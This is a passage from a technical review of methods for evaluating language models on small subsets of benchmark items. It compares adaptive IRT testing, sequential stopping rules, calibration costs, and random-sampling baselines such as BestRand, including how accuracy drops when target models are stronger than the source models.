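Cordero Encinar and colleagues averaged the root-mean-square error over all subset sizes, giving larger subsets more weight. On GPQA with right-or-wrong scores, the full method's error was 20 percent lower than that of the random-sample mean, while random selection with the same predictions gave a 13 percent reduction. On MMLU-Pro, scored by the probability that a model gave to the right answer, the two reductions were 53 and 38 percent. When the targets were the ten strongest models and the source models were much weaker, the full method's reductions fell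 to 16 and 34 percent. A version based on IRT did worse than the random-sample mean on GPQA, but it had only about 46 source models for calibration.

BayesAME stops when its estimate has moved very little over the most recent items and the 95 percent interval for the full score is narrower than a limit the tester sets. The first condition guards against stopping while the estimate is still drifting.

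### How precision rules save items

A precision rule such as those in ATLAS and BayesAME is the natural choice when the tester wants a score. It also works without past results. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied one to 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on about 14,400 items. An interval of plus or minus 3 points required about 15 percent of the items, 2.5 points required 20 percent, 2 points 30 percent, and 1.5 points about half.

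The tester can choose the target precision to suit the decision. Hofmann and colleagues ended one test when the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Sometimes the tester only needs to know whether a model is good enough. Arviv and colleagues simulated a developer who drops every model that scores below 60 points and measures the others to within 2 points. Dropping the weak models early reduced the total share of items used from 50 percent to 30 percent. Other rules end a test when two models are close enough to count as equal, or when a useful improvement has become unlikely.

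### Stopping when a comparison is settled

Stopping at a set precision wastes items when the aim is to rank models. If one model is far ahead, a rough estimate of its ability is enough, while two models of similar ability need much more testing. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) therefore stops testing once the order of the models is clear.

Their method also handles graded scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge model's rating of a summary. They assume a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ = logistic(θ − b) and variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures the noise in the scores. They approximate Fisher information as μ(1 − μ)/k. With k = 1/a², this has the same form as the information for right-or-wrong answers, so the loop can stay the same.

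For two models i and j, the probability that i is better is

Φ((θ_i − θ_j)/√(SE_i² + SE_j²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard errors into a probability. Suppose their estimated abilities are 0.6 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. The gap is then 1.4 combined standard errors, and the probability is 92 percent. The two-sided 95 percent rule requires at least 97.5 percent, so testing continues. Reducing both standard errors to 0.14 would settle the comparison, but it would take about twice as much information.

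After running a few initial items on each model, the method ranks the models and looks for neighbouring pairs whose order is still uncertain. It then runs another item on one model from such a pair, preferring models with a large standard error, few items so far and a low price. Testing ends when the order of every neighbouring pair is settled or the budget runs out, and the method reports unsettled pairs as ties.

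Balkır and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, ranking four held-out models at a time. The method used an average of 87 items for all four models together, or 2 percent of a full evaluation. The average Kendall's τ was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items and 0.71 for a fixed subset of the items that best separated the calibration models. The lead over the fixed subset is small, and the two methods were each best in four of the nine cases.

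The fixed subset was less reliable on unfamiliar models. In another test, the team calibrated on OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models and ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon's Nova family. The fixed subset ordered them correctly in five of the nine cases, but it put most pairs in the wrong order on both versions of TruthfulQA, where its τ was about −0.3 and the adaptive method's was 0.57 and 0.87. A fixed subset's results alone don't reveal such a failure. These figures are rough because three models form only three pairs.

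Stopping early saved 32 percent of the items and 39 percent of the cost compared with giving every model as many items as the most-tested one received, but it lowered τ from 0.78 to 0.75. The method called 51 percent of pairs ties, compared with 26 percent under a full evaluation, and ordered 99 percent of the rest correctly.

### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

The usual 95 percent confidence interval misses the true value 5 percent of the time if the tester calculates it once, after a number of items fixed in advance. A tester who recalculates it after every batch and stops at the first clear result has another chance of error each time. If two models are equally good, the tester will wrongly declare a winner 5 percent of the time with one calculation, about 14 percent with five evenly spaced calculations, and about 19 percent with ten.

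Leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5 percent made at least one false statement in 30 to 51 percent of runs. With a single planned check, they did so in less than 4 percent of runs.

One solution, the group sequential test, comes from medical trials, which face the same problem. The tester fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and requires stronger evidence at each one. With Pocock's version and five looks, a difference must reach 2.41 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. This keeps the overall error rate at 5 percent, but makes a confidence interval at the final look 23 percent wider than an ordinary one.

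Arviv and colleagues used this method to compare 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. For pairs more than 2 points apart, the test usually saved at least 60 percent of the items, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. The sequential test separated 76 percent of the pairs, compared with 55 percent for a fixed sample of 1,200 items. It could continue to the end of the benchmark, though, so the higher figure does not mean it is more powerful for the same number of items. Its advantage is that it uses extra items only for the pairs that need them.

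Khosravi and Huo removed the need to plan the looks. Their method can be pictured as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction λ of it on each item, betting that model A will score higher than model B. In the simplest case, each item multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ × (score of A − score of B)

If A is not better than B, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every item and declare A better as soon as the money reaches 20 units. With λ = 0.25, this would take 14 items that A solves and B fails, if there were no items that B solves and A fails. Khosravi and Huo combined such bets for all pairs and reduced the error rate in their simulation to 1.6 percent.

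In a test with real results from 395 models, their method determined whether each model was in the top three on MMLU with 6.2 percent of a full evaluation. Most of those models were far from the top three, and for the best twenty alone the figure was 31 percent. Models with similar scores remained hard to rank on small benchmarks. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, the method had resolved almost none of the differences among the top twenty.

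Many adaptive tests use neither correction. Balkır and colleagues check an ordinary probability after every item, and they acknowledge that their 5 percent error rate applies to each pair separately. With five models, the chance of at least one wrong order could reach about 18 percent. Bayesian statisticians reply to the objection about repeated looks that a Bayesian estimate depends only on the prior and the answers, so its meaning does not change with the reason for stopping (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026). This argument is only as sound as the prior and the model of the answers, and it does not guarantee that repeated tests would be wrong only 5 percent of the time.

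Khosravi and Huo's guarantee requires items in random order, which rules out adaptive selection, and *Knowing When to Stop* warns that adaptive selection may undermine the stopping decision. An IRT test corrects for the difficulty of the chosen items, so the risk there comes mainly from wrong item parameters. To combine adaptive selection with a guarantee, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) designs the selection rule and the intervals together, so that the intervals remain valid each time the tester checks the results.

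### The practical costs of adapting

Waiting for each answer before choosing the next item adds little time with multiple-choice questions but a lot with agents. If every task takes 44 minutes, as Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2, then 50 tasks in a row take 37 hours. A fixed subset could run in parallel and finish in under an hour, given enough machines. Choosing ten tasks at a time would cut the adaptive test to five rounds, which would take less than four hours. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that selecting items in batches gave similar accuracy to selecting them one at a time. A tester can also run several models or benchmarks side by side.

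Because different models get different items, comparisons between them depend on the calibration. If an item's difficulty estimate is wrong, the error may affect only one of the two models being compared. The problem is smaller for models of similar ability, because the test tends to give them similar items. It is more serious when a weak model gets only easy items and a strong one only hard items, since only the calibration then connects their results. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete log of each test so that others can reproduce it.

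The share of right answers in an adaptive test does not by itself measure a model's ability, because the test selects items that the model has about an even chance of solving. Weak and strong models can both end up near 50 percent. Testers should report the ability estimate with its standard error, or convert it into an estimate of the full score. The conversion also depends on the calibration, and readers who see only the final percentage may not realise that most of it is a prediction.

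Finally, a few highly discriminating items can appear in almost every test. The basic loop even starts every model with the same item. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could tune their models to items they expect to come up. An error in the parameters of a frequently used item would also affect many models at once. ATLAS reduces both risks by choosing at random among the five best items, although it also starts every test with the same item. On average, two ATLAS tests on the same benchmark shared between 11 and 23 percent of their items. Random choice makes the selected item slightly less informative at most steps. It also cannot protect a benchmark whose questions are already public, because developers can train on all of them.

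## What must be known before any saving: past results, calibration and upkeep

Most of the methods described so far shift computation from the target model's evaluation to an earlier stage. The target can run a hundred items instead of 14,000 only because other models have already run all 14,000. Evaluators may have to repeat those earlier runs when the benchmark, the models or the test setup changes.

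### How many full runs come first

The table shows how many fully tested models each method used in its main experiments. The last column gives the number of later tests needed to save as much testing as those full evaluations required, if each later test runs 10 percent of the benchmark.

| | Fully tested models | Later tests to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Random-sample mean | 0 | 0 |
| Anchor Points | 10 | 12 |
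| mRMR with regression | 15 to 50 | 17 to 56 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 102 | 114 |
| tinyBenchmarks | about 300 | 334 |
| ATLAS | more than 3,000 | more than 3,300 |
| metabench | more than 5,000 | more than 5,500 |

Some of these methods might work with fewer models, but Cordero Encinar and colleagues say that reliable IRT parameters require hundreds or thousands. A longer benchmark does not reduce this requirement. In the simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), extra items made the ability estimates more accurate but barely improved the item parameter estimates.

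### The break-even point

If calibration takes M full runs and each later test saves a share s of a run, then calibration and m tests together take M + m(1 − s) full runs, compared with m for testing every model in full. The two totals are equal when m = M/s. With 30 source models and a subset of 10 percent, M = 30 and s = 0.9, so M/s is about 33.3 and the method takes fewer runs in total from the 34th test onward.

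This comparison overstates the method's savings, because the tester could also have drawn a random sample. In the tests by Bowyer and colleagues, mRMR with kernel ridge had an average error of 1.54 points on 10 percent of the items, compared with 2.80 for a random sample of the same size. By the standard-error formula, a random sample would need about 27 percent of the items to reach an error of 1.54. The method therefore saves only 17 percent of a full run per test, and it takes about 180 tests to make up for running the 30 source models.

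If the past results are public, M is zero for the tester, which is why much of the research in this field relies on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Truong and colleagues have published difficulty estimates for 22 HELM datasets and built adaptive testing into HELM, so its users can skip calibration. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, comes with calibrated parameters for its 615 public prompts. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a community repository that stores results from many evaluations, including item-level results, in a common format.

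Public results are useful only if they come from a similar setup. Ling and colleagues say that the full and short evaluations should use the same prompts, judges, decoding settings and agent harness (the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools). They also recommend reporting model calls, judge calls, human review and elapsed time separately, since a method can reduce one and increase another.

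### Predicting difficulty from the text of an item

Even with a good set of source models, each new item normally needs answers from many of them. Truong and colleagues avoid this by predicting an item's difficulty from its text, which they call amortized calibration:

1. Put a short description of the dataset in front of the question and feed both to Llama-3-8B, an open language model. Take the model's internal representation of the text, a list of 4,096 numbers.
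2. Predict the difficulty as a weighted sum of those numbers, using the same weights for every question.
3. Adjust the weights until the predicted difficulties make the source models' answers as likely as possible under the Rasch model.
4. For a new question, compute the 4,096 numbers and apply the weights. No source model has to answer it.

Truong and colleagues tested this on 22 datasets with 172 models and 217,268 questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. On hidden answers, ordinary calibration averaged 83 percent across the datasets, and difficulties predicted from text gave similar results. The method still needs source models to learn the weights, so it saves money only on items added after the first batch.

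Adaptive tests need a large bank of questions, and easy calibration makes it practical to add more. In one simulation, an adaptive test with a large bank reached its target reliability after 31 questions, but a much smaller bank had too few suitable questions to match that result. The team therefore trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write questions of a requested difficulty. They fine-tuned it on the existing questions, then used reinforcement learning to reward questions whose predicted difficulty was close to the request. For each question, the system writes 64 candidates and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the one requested.

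The average gap between requested and predicted difficulty was 0.15 on test inputs. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the same predictor was used to train the generator, pick the winning candidate and measure the gap. A better check used 1,000 generated questions for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and real answers from 35 models. For the eight models left out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those estimated from the original questions. Truong and colleagues still want human experts to review generated questions for bias.

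Their main saving comes from adaptive testing, not from the difficulty predictor. To reach a reliability of 95 percent, meaning that only 5 percent of the variation in ability estimates is error, adaptive tests needed 53 percent fewer questions than random ones on average, and up to 86 percent fewer. The 200 test-takers were simulated to follow the Rasch model exactly. Real language models don't, so these figures are closer to a best case.

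### Choosing items without a response matrix

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses no past results. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-4o rates, from 0 to 5, how much each item requires each of 16 skills and areas of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or social science. The method compresses these ratings to three numbers per item, clusters the items and runs the target model on the most central item in each cluster.

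It then makes two estimates of the full score. One weights the answers by cluster size. The other fits 16 curves, each showing how the target's success falls as one demand rises, and predicts the result on every unasked item from the average of the curves. The final score blends the two estimates, much like gp-IRT.

Scores estimated from 143 of the Open LLM Leaderboard's 28,659 items were off by an average of 2.9 points for the 95 newest models. A faster version, Scales++ Lite, replaces GPT-4o with a small neural network and rates all the leaderboard's items in under 20 minutes.

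Bean and colleagues describe the preparation as 18 times cheaper than that of IRT methods, because it takes 16 model calls per item instead of about 300. This assumes that every call costs the same. Rating an agent task costs far less than running it, so the saving there could be much larger. But a GPT-4o rating may cost more than an answer from a small open model, which would reduce the saving.

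Bean and colleagues' own transfer tests also weaken the claim. When the response-based methods had only 16 source models, and so used the same number of calls per item as Scales++, their errors were 1.7 to 1.8 points, compared with 1.9 to 2.0 for Scales++. The reported 63 percent reduction in error relative to random selection is also puzzling, because it implies an error of about 8 points for random items. By the standard-error formula, an estimate from 143 items drawn at random from the whole pool should be off by only about 3 points for a model with a full score of 70 percent. Scales++ may therefore have little advantage over a well-drawn random sample.

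*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) chooses items by the neurons they activate in a model. One open "indicator" model answers the whole benchmark, and the method records which of its neurons contribute most to each answer. It first picks the item that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the item that activates the most new ones. The only preparation needed is one full run of a small model.

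Across four benchmarks and 17 models, the average Kendall's τ was above 0.9 for subsets of 5 percent and above 0.95 for subsets of 10 percent. Random selection again came close, with a τ of 0.86 on 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.89 for EffiEval and 0.88 for the tinyBenchmarks subset.

EffiEval is designed to preserve the ranking of models, and its estimates of their scores can be inaccurate. On GSM8K, 100 items chosen by EffiEval had an average error of 4.1 points, compared with 2.9 for random items. The choice of indicator, the model used to select the items, also matters. A subset of 2,082 MMLU items chosen with Llama-3.1-8B had an error of 0.9 points, while a subset of the same size chosen with Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 10.9 points and ranked the models less well than random items did. Wang and colleagues found that some of the questions chosen with Qwen were too easy to separate the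 models. A tester without past results would have no warning of this problem.

### Adding benchmarks while old parameters stay fixed

A test suite usually grows over time, and recalibrating it can make old results useless for comparison because the zero of the ability scale depends on the source models. If next year's source models are one unit stronger, a fresh calibration lowers every existing ability and difficulty estimate by one unit, even though the old models haven't changed.

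Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, solve this with fixed parameter calibration, a standard technique in human testing. They calibrate the first benchmark in the usual way and choose anchors from clusters of item parameters. For each new benchmark, they run the source models on it and fit the new items while holding the parameters of all earlier anchors fixed. This keeps the scale fixed, so abilities measured in different years remain comparable.

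The team added benchmarks one at a time in random order, using 395 models on the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the average error was 2 to 3 points and did not accumulate as the suite grew. On the leaderboard, Spearman's ρ was 0.94, the same as with full recalibration and slightly above the 0.91 for random items. Each addition took the same amount of work, while full recalibration took more as the suite grew.

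The method still needs source models' results on the whole of each new benchmark. Twenty-five source models were enough for MMLU but too few for the leaderboard, where about 100 gave reliable results. The source models also need to be strong enough to solve some of the benchmark's hardest items.

Fixing the parameters assumes that the anchors don't change. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), from research on human tests, describes a looser method that calibrates each period's data once and combines the result with earlier estimates. The work needed for an update therefore depends only on the amount of new data.

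### A production agent and 574 past runs

A company that tests one product repeatedly may already have the past results. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports on an analytics agent at Meta that answers data questions for tens of thousands of monthly users. Its main benchmark has 519 questions written by the company's analysts, and a full run takes about three hours. She and Lin collected 574 runs over 52 days, calibrated on the 287 from the first 28 days, and tested on the later 287.

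They compared random sampling with three ways of using the history:

- Caching skips questions that nearly always passed, or nearly always failed, during the previous week, and reuses the usual verdict.
- Fixed subsets come in several versions. The simplest sorts the questions by Rasch difficulty, divides them into equal groups and takes the middle question of each. Others use clusters, as tinyBenchmarks does.
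- Adaptive testing uses either one ability per run or several.

The table gives average estimation errors in percentage points. Both kinds of fixed subset use the gp-IRT estimate.

| Questions run | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.41 | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subset, clusters of past results | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.12 | 1.27 |
| Fixed subset, difficulty groups | 3.28 | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
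| Adaptive, one ability | 6.46 | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 2.81 | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Adaptive testing that models several abilities was the most accurate method with 100 or more questions. With 200 questions (38.5 percent of a full run), its error was 1.03 points. A random sample would need about 330 questions to match that error.

Choosing questions by cluster fell behind random sampling at 200 questions. She and Lin suggest that versions of a single agent produce fewer distinct patterns of answers than a varied set of language models. Random sampling is also harder to beat when the subset is a large part of the benchmark.

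Caching gave inaccurate scores but good rankings. With 39 percent of the questions run, its error was 4.6 points, but its Kendall's τ was 0.85, slightly higher than that of a random sample of the same size. All runs on the same day use the same cached verdicts, which probably shifts their scores by similar amounts.

Fitting several abilities may not work as well on other benchmarks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* fitted models with two abilities to 15 small benchmarks. A standard check of whether repeated fits agree should give a value close to 1, but it was 1.48 or higher on 14 of them. Unstable parameters can still predict scores well, so a tester should judge such a model by its errors on held-out runs.

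The company chose the difficulty groups, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, even though adaptive testing was more accurate. The fixed subsets suited an evaluation system built to run questions in parallel, and they let developers compare results on the same questions from one version to the next. At 200 questions, the error is 1.40 points, compared with 1.03 for adaptive testing. A random sample would need about 260 questions to match 1.40, so using past results saves roughly 60 questions per run.

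She and Lin also applied the subsets, without recalibration, to 299 runs of five other agent families with different frameworks, tools and models. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. But within one family of 51 runs, the 200-question subset ranked the runs less accurately than random questions did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.36 compared with 0.45.

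Very little history was enough for calibration. With 200 questions, calibrating on 14 runs from a single day gave an error of 1.41 points, practically the same as calibrating on 287 runs from four weeks. The method only needs a rough ranking of the questions by difficulty, and the agent was mature and changed little from day to day.

The study covered one benchmark over less than two months. It did not measure how often a short test would miss a regression (a change that makes the agent worse) or reverse a decision to release. With an average error of 1.4 points, a short test could miss a one-point drop.

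### When a subset needs renewal

Leaked items distort scores more on a short test than on a full one. Suppose a model answers three items correctly only because it saw the answers in training. Its score rises by 3 points on a test of 100 equally weighted anchors, but by only 0.02 points on a benchmark of 14,000 items. Under fixed parameter calibration, leaked anchors would also make new models look more able than they are. Truong and colleagues say that testers must replace leaked questions and calibrate the replacements. To detect leakage, *GIM* compares results on public and private items, since training on leaked answers should help only with the public ones.

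A subset can also become too easy for new models. If every recent model solves the same 60 of its 100 items, only the other 40 can separate them. To address this, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new items near the limit of the target model's ability and places them on the existing difficulty scale. The next section covers how much accuracy the methods lose on stronger models.

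Changing the prompt or agent harness matters most when it affects some items more than others. If a new harness makes every item easier by the same amount on the IRT scale, the model's estimated ability rises and the calibration still holds. But if the harness adds web search, factual questions may become easy while logic puzzles stay hard, in which case the old difficulty estimates are wrong. Ling and colleagues advise testing such changes separately from the short test. For example, a tester can run the whole benchmark once with each setup.

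The most direct check, recommended by She and Lin, is to run the full benchmark occasionally and compare its score with the estimate from the subset. When the average error is 1.4 points, a single gap of 3 points may be chance, but gaps that keep the same sign over many runs point to a bias. They also recommend recalibrating after major changes to the models, prompts, tools or execution system, or when results on individual questions show a lasting shift.

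IRT helps to spot those shifts. Suppose the calibration gives 20 new models a 60 percent chance each on some item, and 19 of them solve it. If the models were independent, 19 or more would solve it by luck about once in 1,900 cases. The item has probably leaked or become easier for another reason. Technical faults can also cause shifts. In *GIM*, 2.3 percent of the attempts by GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting failed for technical reasons, and counting them as wrong answers put that setting below the next one down. *GIM* treats such attempts as missing data instead.

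Each renewal restarts the break-even count. In the production study, each test on the 200-question subset saves 61.5 percent of a run. If the company had to make calibration runs that it would not otherwise make, it would need 23 tests to make up for 14 runs and 467 tests to make up for 287. At the study's later pace of about 12 runs a day, that would take two days for 14 calibration runs and 39 days for 287.

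## Comparisons with random sampling and tests on stronger models

Most of the errors reported so far come from tests that split one collection of models at random, so the target models resemble the source models and the methods interpolate. A developer with a new flagship model may have to extrapolate, because the target may be stronger than every source model. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 11 methods under both conditions, and the best methods for similar models were among the worst for stronger ones.

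### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

The 19 benchmarks were six from HELM-Lite, five from GLUE, seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and ImageNet, a test for image classifiers. Each had item-level results for 83 to 448 models. For interpolation, a random three quarters of the models served as source models and the rest as targets. For extrapolation, the weakest half were the source models and the strongest 30 percent were the targets.

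Earlier sections described all but three of the methods. Lasso is a regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero, so fitting it also selects the items. Double optimization uses gradient descent to adjust the choice of items and their weights together. The principal-components method fills in the missing results from a few patterns common to all models.

The table gives average estimation errors in percentage points.

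| | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Anchor Points, cluster weights | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Double optimization | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
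| Anchor Point Predictor | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Random subset, ridge | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

For similar target models, ridge regression on a random subset reduced the error by 37 percent on average, compared with averaging a random sample. Choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets increased the reduction only to 42 percent. gp-IRT, which chooses its items by clustering, and AIPW with random items each reduced the error by 30 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from the estimation method rather than the choice of items.

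Zhang and colleagues also write that plain random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even with similar targets, but their own averages support this only for stronger targets. With similar targets, the plain average of 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, while the two best regressions had errors of 2.7 and 2.9 points with 50. Doubling a random sample cuts its error by about 30 percent, so a method that cuts error by 37 or 42 percent helps more than doubling the items. For these targets, the errors were about equal with 200 random items and 100 chosen ones. With stronger targets, 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 had 4.0.

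For stronger target models, AIPW was the only method that beat the random-sample mean on average. It did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it reduced the error by only 13 percent, and by only 2 percent with 200 items. The gain shrank partly because 13 of the benchmarks have fewer than 1,200 items, and AIPW helps less when the subset is a large share of the benchmark. Ridge regression on a random subset had about three times the error of the random-sample mean.

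### Why a fitted formula underestimates a stronger model

Suppose the source models have full scores between 40 and 70 percent, and the tester draws 50 items at random. Every source model solves ten of these items and none solves another ten. The remaining 30 separate the models: the weakest source model solves 10 of them and the strongest solves 25. A straight line through these results is

estimate = 20 + 2 × (number solved among the 30)

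This gives the correct 40 for the weakest source model and 70 for the strongest. Suppose a new model has a full score of 90 percent. It solves 45 of the 50 items: the ten easy ones, all 30 in the middle and five of the hard ones. The plain average is 90, but the formula gives 80.

No source model solved the hard items. An item with the same result for every source model cannot explain any difference between their scores, so ridge regression gives it a weight of exactly zero. The new model's correct answers to the hard items therefore do not raise its estimate, and a model that solved all 50 would also get 80. The ridge penalty lowers the estimate further. A larger subset contains more hard items, but they also get a weight of zero, which is why the regression was still 11 points off with 200 items. A subset of only medium-difficulty items is even worse, because it includes no answers to hard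 items that could be used to correct the estimate.

AIPW does better because it fits its regression to the target's own answers and then subtracts the regression's average error on a random subset. The weighted anchor score also uses the target's answers directly, but clustering on right and wrong answers tends to put all the items that no source model solved in one group with one anchor, because their past results are identical. In the example, that anchor would represent a fifth of the benchmark. If the new model can solve half of the group, the estimate will be 10 points too high or too low, depending on whether it solves the anchor.

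### How similarity limits the methods

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each target's pattern of right and wrong answers matched those of the source models. If two models have full scores p and q and their results are otherwise unrelated, they will get the same result on a share

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the items. If they actually match on a share o, their similarity is

(o − e)/(1 − e)

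which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical results. The target's similarity is the average of this value over all source models.

A large difference in strength limits similarity. A model that scores 90 percent and one that scores 60 percent can match on at most 70 percent of the items. Chance agreement is 58 percent, so their similarity is at most 0.12/0.42, or 0.29. For models that score 65 and 60 percent, the limit is 0.89.

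The team then compared similarity with estimation error. They divided each error by √(p(1 − p)) because scores near 100 percent are easier to estimate from any sample. For ridge regression on a random subset, the correlation was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, so less similar targets tended to have larger errors. AIPW showed the same tendency, because its precision depends on how well the source models' results predict the target's. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than plain random sampling with 100, but it did worse on the least similar targets. The error of plain random sampling was almost unrelated to similarity.

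A model from a new family is less of a problem than a model at a new level of ability. When Bowyer and colleagues removed a whole family from the source models, the error of their best regression hardly changed, because the remaining models covered the same range of scores.

### A second test with the same result

Bowyer and colleagues, who favour regression, ran their own extrapolation test on the seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, using subsets containing 10 percent of each benchmark. They drew 30 source models from either the weakest 50 percent or the weakest 70 percent of models and estimated the scores of the strongest 30 percent. The errors are again in percentage points.

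| | Similar targets | Stronger targets, sources from the weakest 70% | Stronger targets, sources from the weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| Random sample, plain average | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| gp-IRT | 1.85 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Anchor Points | 3.77 | 7.52 | 9.04 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge | 1.93 | 7.36 | 10.46 |
| mRMR with kernel ridge | 1.54 | 7.58 | 10.54 |

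AIPW again ranks first, followed by the plain average and gp-IRT, and the regressions are far behind. AIPW's lead over the plain average is small, and their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap.

The regressions also ranked the strong models badly, so their errors were more than a uniform bias. With source models from the weakest half, Kendall's τ for mRMR with kernel ridge fell from 0.84 to 0.51, which means it put about a quarter of the model pairs in the wrong order. The plain average of a random sample had a τ of 0.76, or about one wrong pair in eight.

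Both studies test under harsher conditions than many testers face, because a tester can usually include the strongest existing models among the source models, and the next release may be only a few points better. When the source models in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet data were limited to scores below 80 percent, ridge regression still beat random sampling for targets in that range but became much less accurate for better ones. The error for a target just above the range would probably be smaller than the averages in the tables suggest. But a tester can't know in advance how far above the range a new model lies, since the evaluation is meant to measure that.

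BayesAME and BestRand have now also kept an advantage on stronger models, as AIPW did earlier. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested BayesAME on the ten strongest models in their data, where it kept part of its lead over random sampling. BestRand uses past results only to avoid an unlucky random draw.

### The long tail of bad random draws

Ling and colleagues developed BestRand in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, starting from a mathematical account of what goes wrong when several models share one random subset. Such a subset may happen to be easier than the benchmark, which raises nearly all the models' scores at once. If SE is the standard error for one model, M is the number of target models, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results across items, then the average shift of the M scores has a standard deviation of

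SE × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

This assumes that all models have the same standard error and that all pairs have the same correlation.

For 100 items from a benchmark of 14,000 and models that score about 70 percent, the SE is 4.6 points. With 20 models and a ρ of 0.4, the shift has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so about one draw in 22 will move the average score by 6 points or more. If the models' results were unrelated, the standard deviation would be 1.0 point and a 6-point shift would practically never happen. Testing more models does not eliminate the shift, because the ρ term does not shrink as M grows.

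The average error over the models must be at least as large as this common shift. Most draws give moderate errors, but a few give much larger ones, which form the long tail in the paper's analysis. A random sample usually works well, but a tester who publishes one fixed subset draws only once, so a bad draw affects everyone who uses that subset.

BestRand reduces the risk in four steps:

1. Draw a random pool of items four times as large as the planned subset, and run five probe models on it. If the benchmark is too small for such a pool, use all of it.
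2. Record each probe model's average on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets from the pool and calculate each probe's average on every one. This needs no new model runs.
4. Keep the subset with the smallest sum of squared differences between the probes' averages on the subset and on the pool. Run the target models on it and report their plain averages.

For example, suppose two probes average 60 and 75 percent on the pool. On one subset they average 64 and 80 percent, so the sum is 4² + 5² = 41. On another they average 61 and 73 percent, so the sum is 1² + 2² = 5. BestRand picks the second subset because the first is too easy.

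### BestRand on 70 benchmarks

Ling and colleagues compared BestRand with other methods on 70 benchmarks, using only five source models and subsets of 2 to 50 percent. One of the other methods, ZipBench, is also designed for small calibration budgets. It creates artificial source models by majority vote among real ones and then clusters the items with IRT. The first three columns of the table give average errors over all subset sizes. The last column comes from a separate test with 20 percent subsets, in which the source models were weaker than the targets.

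| | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 | 1.74 |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 | 2.43 |
| Random sample, plain average | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 | 2.02 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 | 2.46 |
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 | 5.63 |
| SparseEval, neural network | 11.87 | 13.67 | 11.74 | 16.43 |

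The errors on agent benchmarks are larger partly because some of these benchmarks have few tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89, so a 2 percent subset contains only two.

*ZipBench* (2026) reports a test on stronger models in which ZipBench had an average error of 3.2 points and tinyBenchmarks 3.9, but it doesn't compare them with a random sample. The last column includes that comparison, and a plain random sample beat both methods. It also beat both when the targets came from new families and when they were released after all the source models, and BestRand beat the random sample each time. BestRand transfers well because the final score is a plain average of the target's own answers, so even if the probes are a poor guide to the target, the subset is still roughly as good as a random one.

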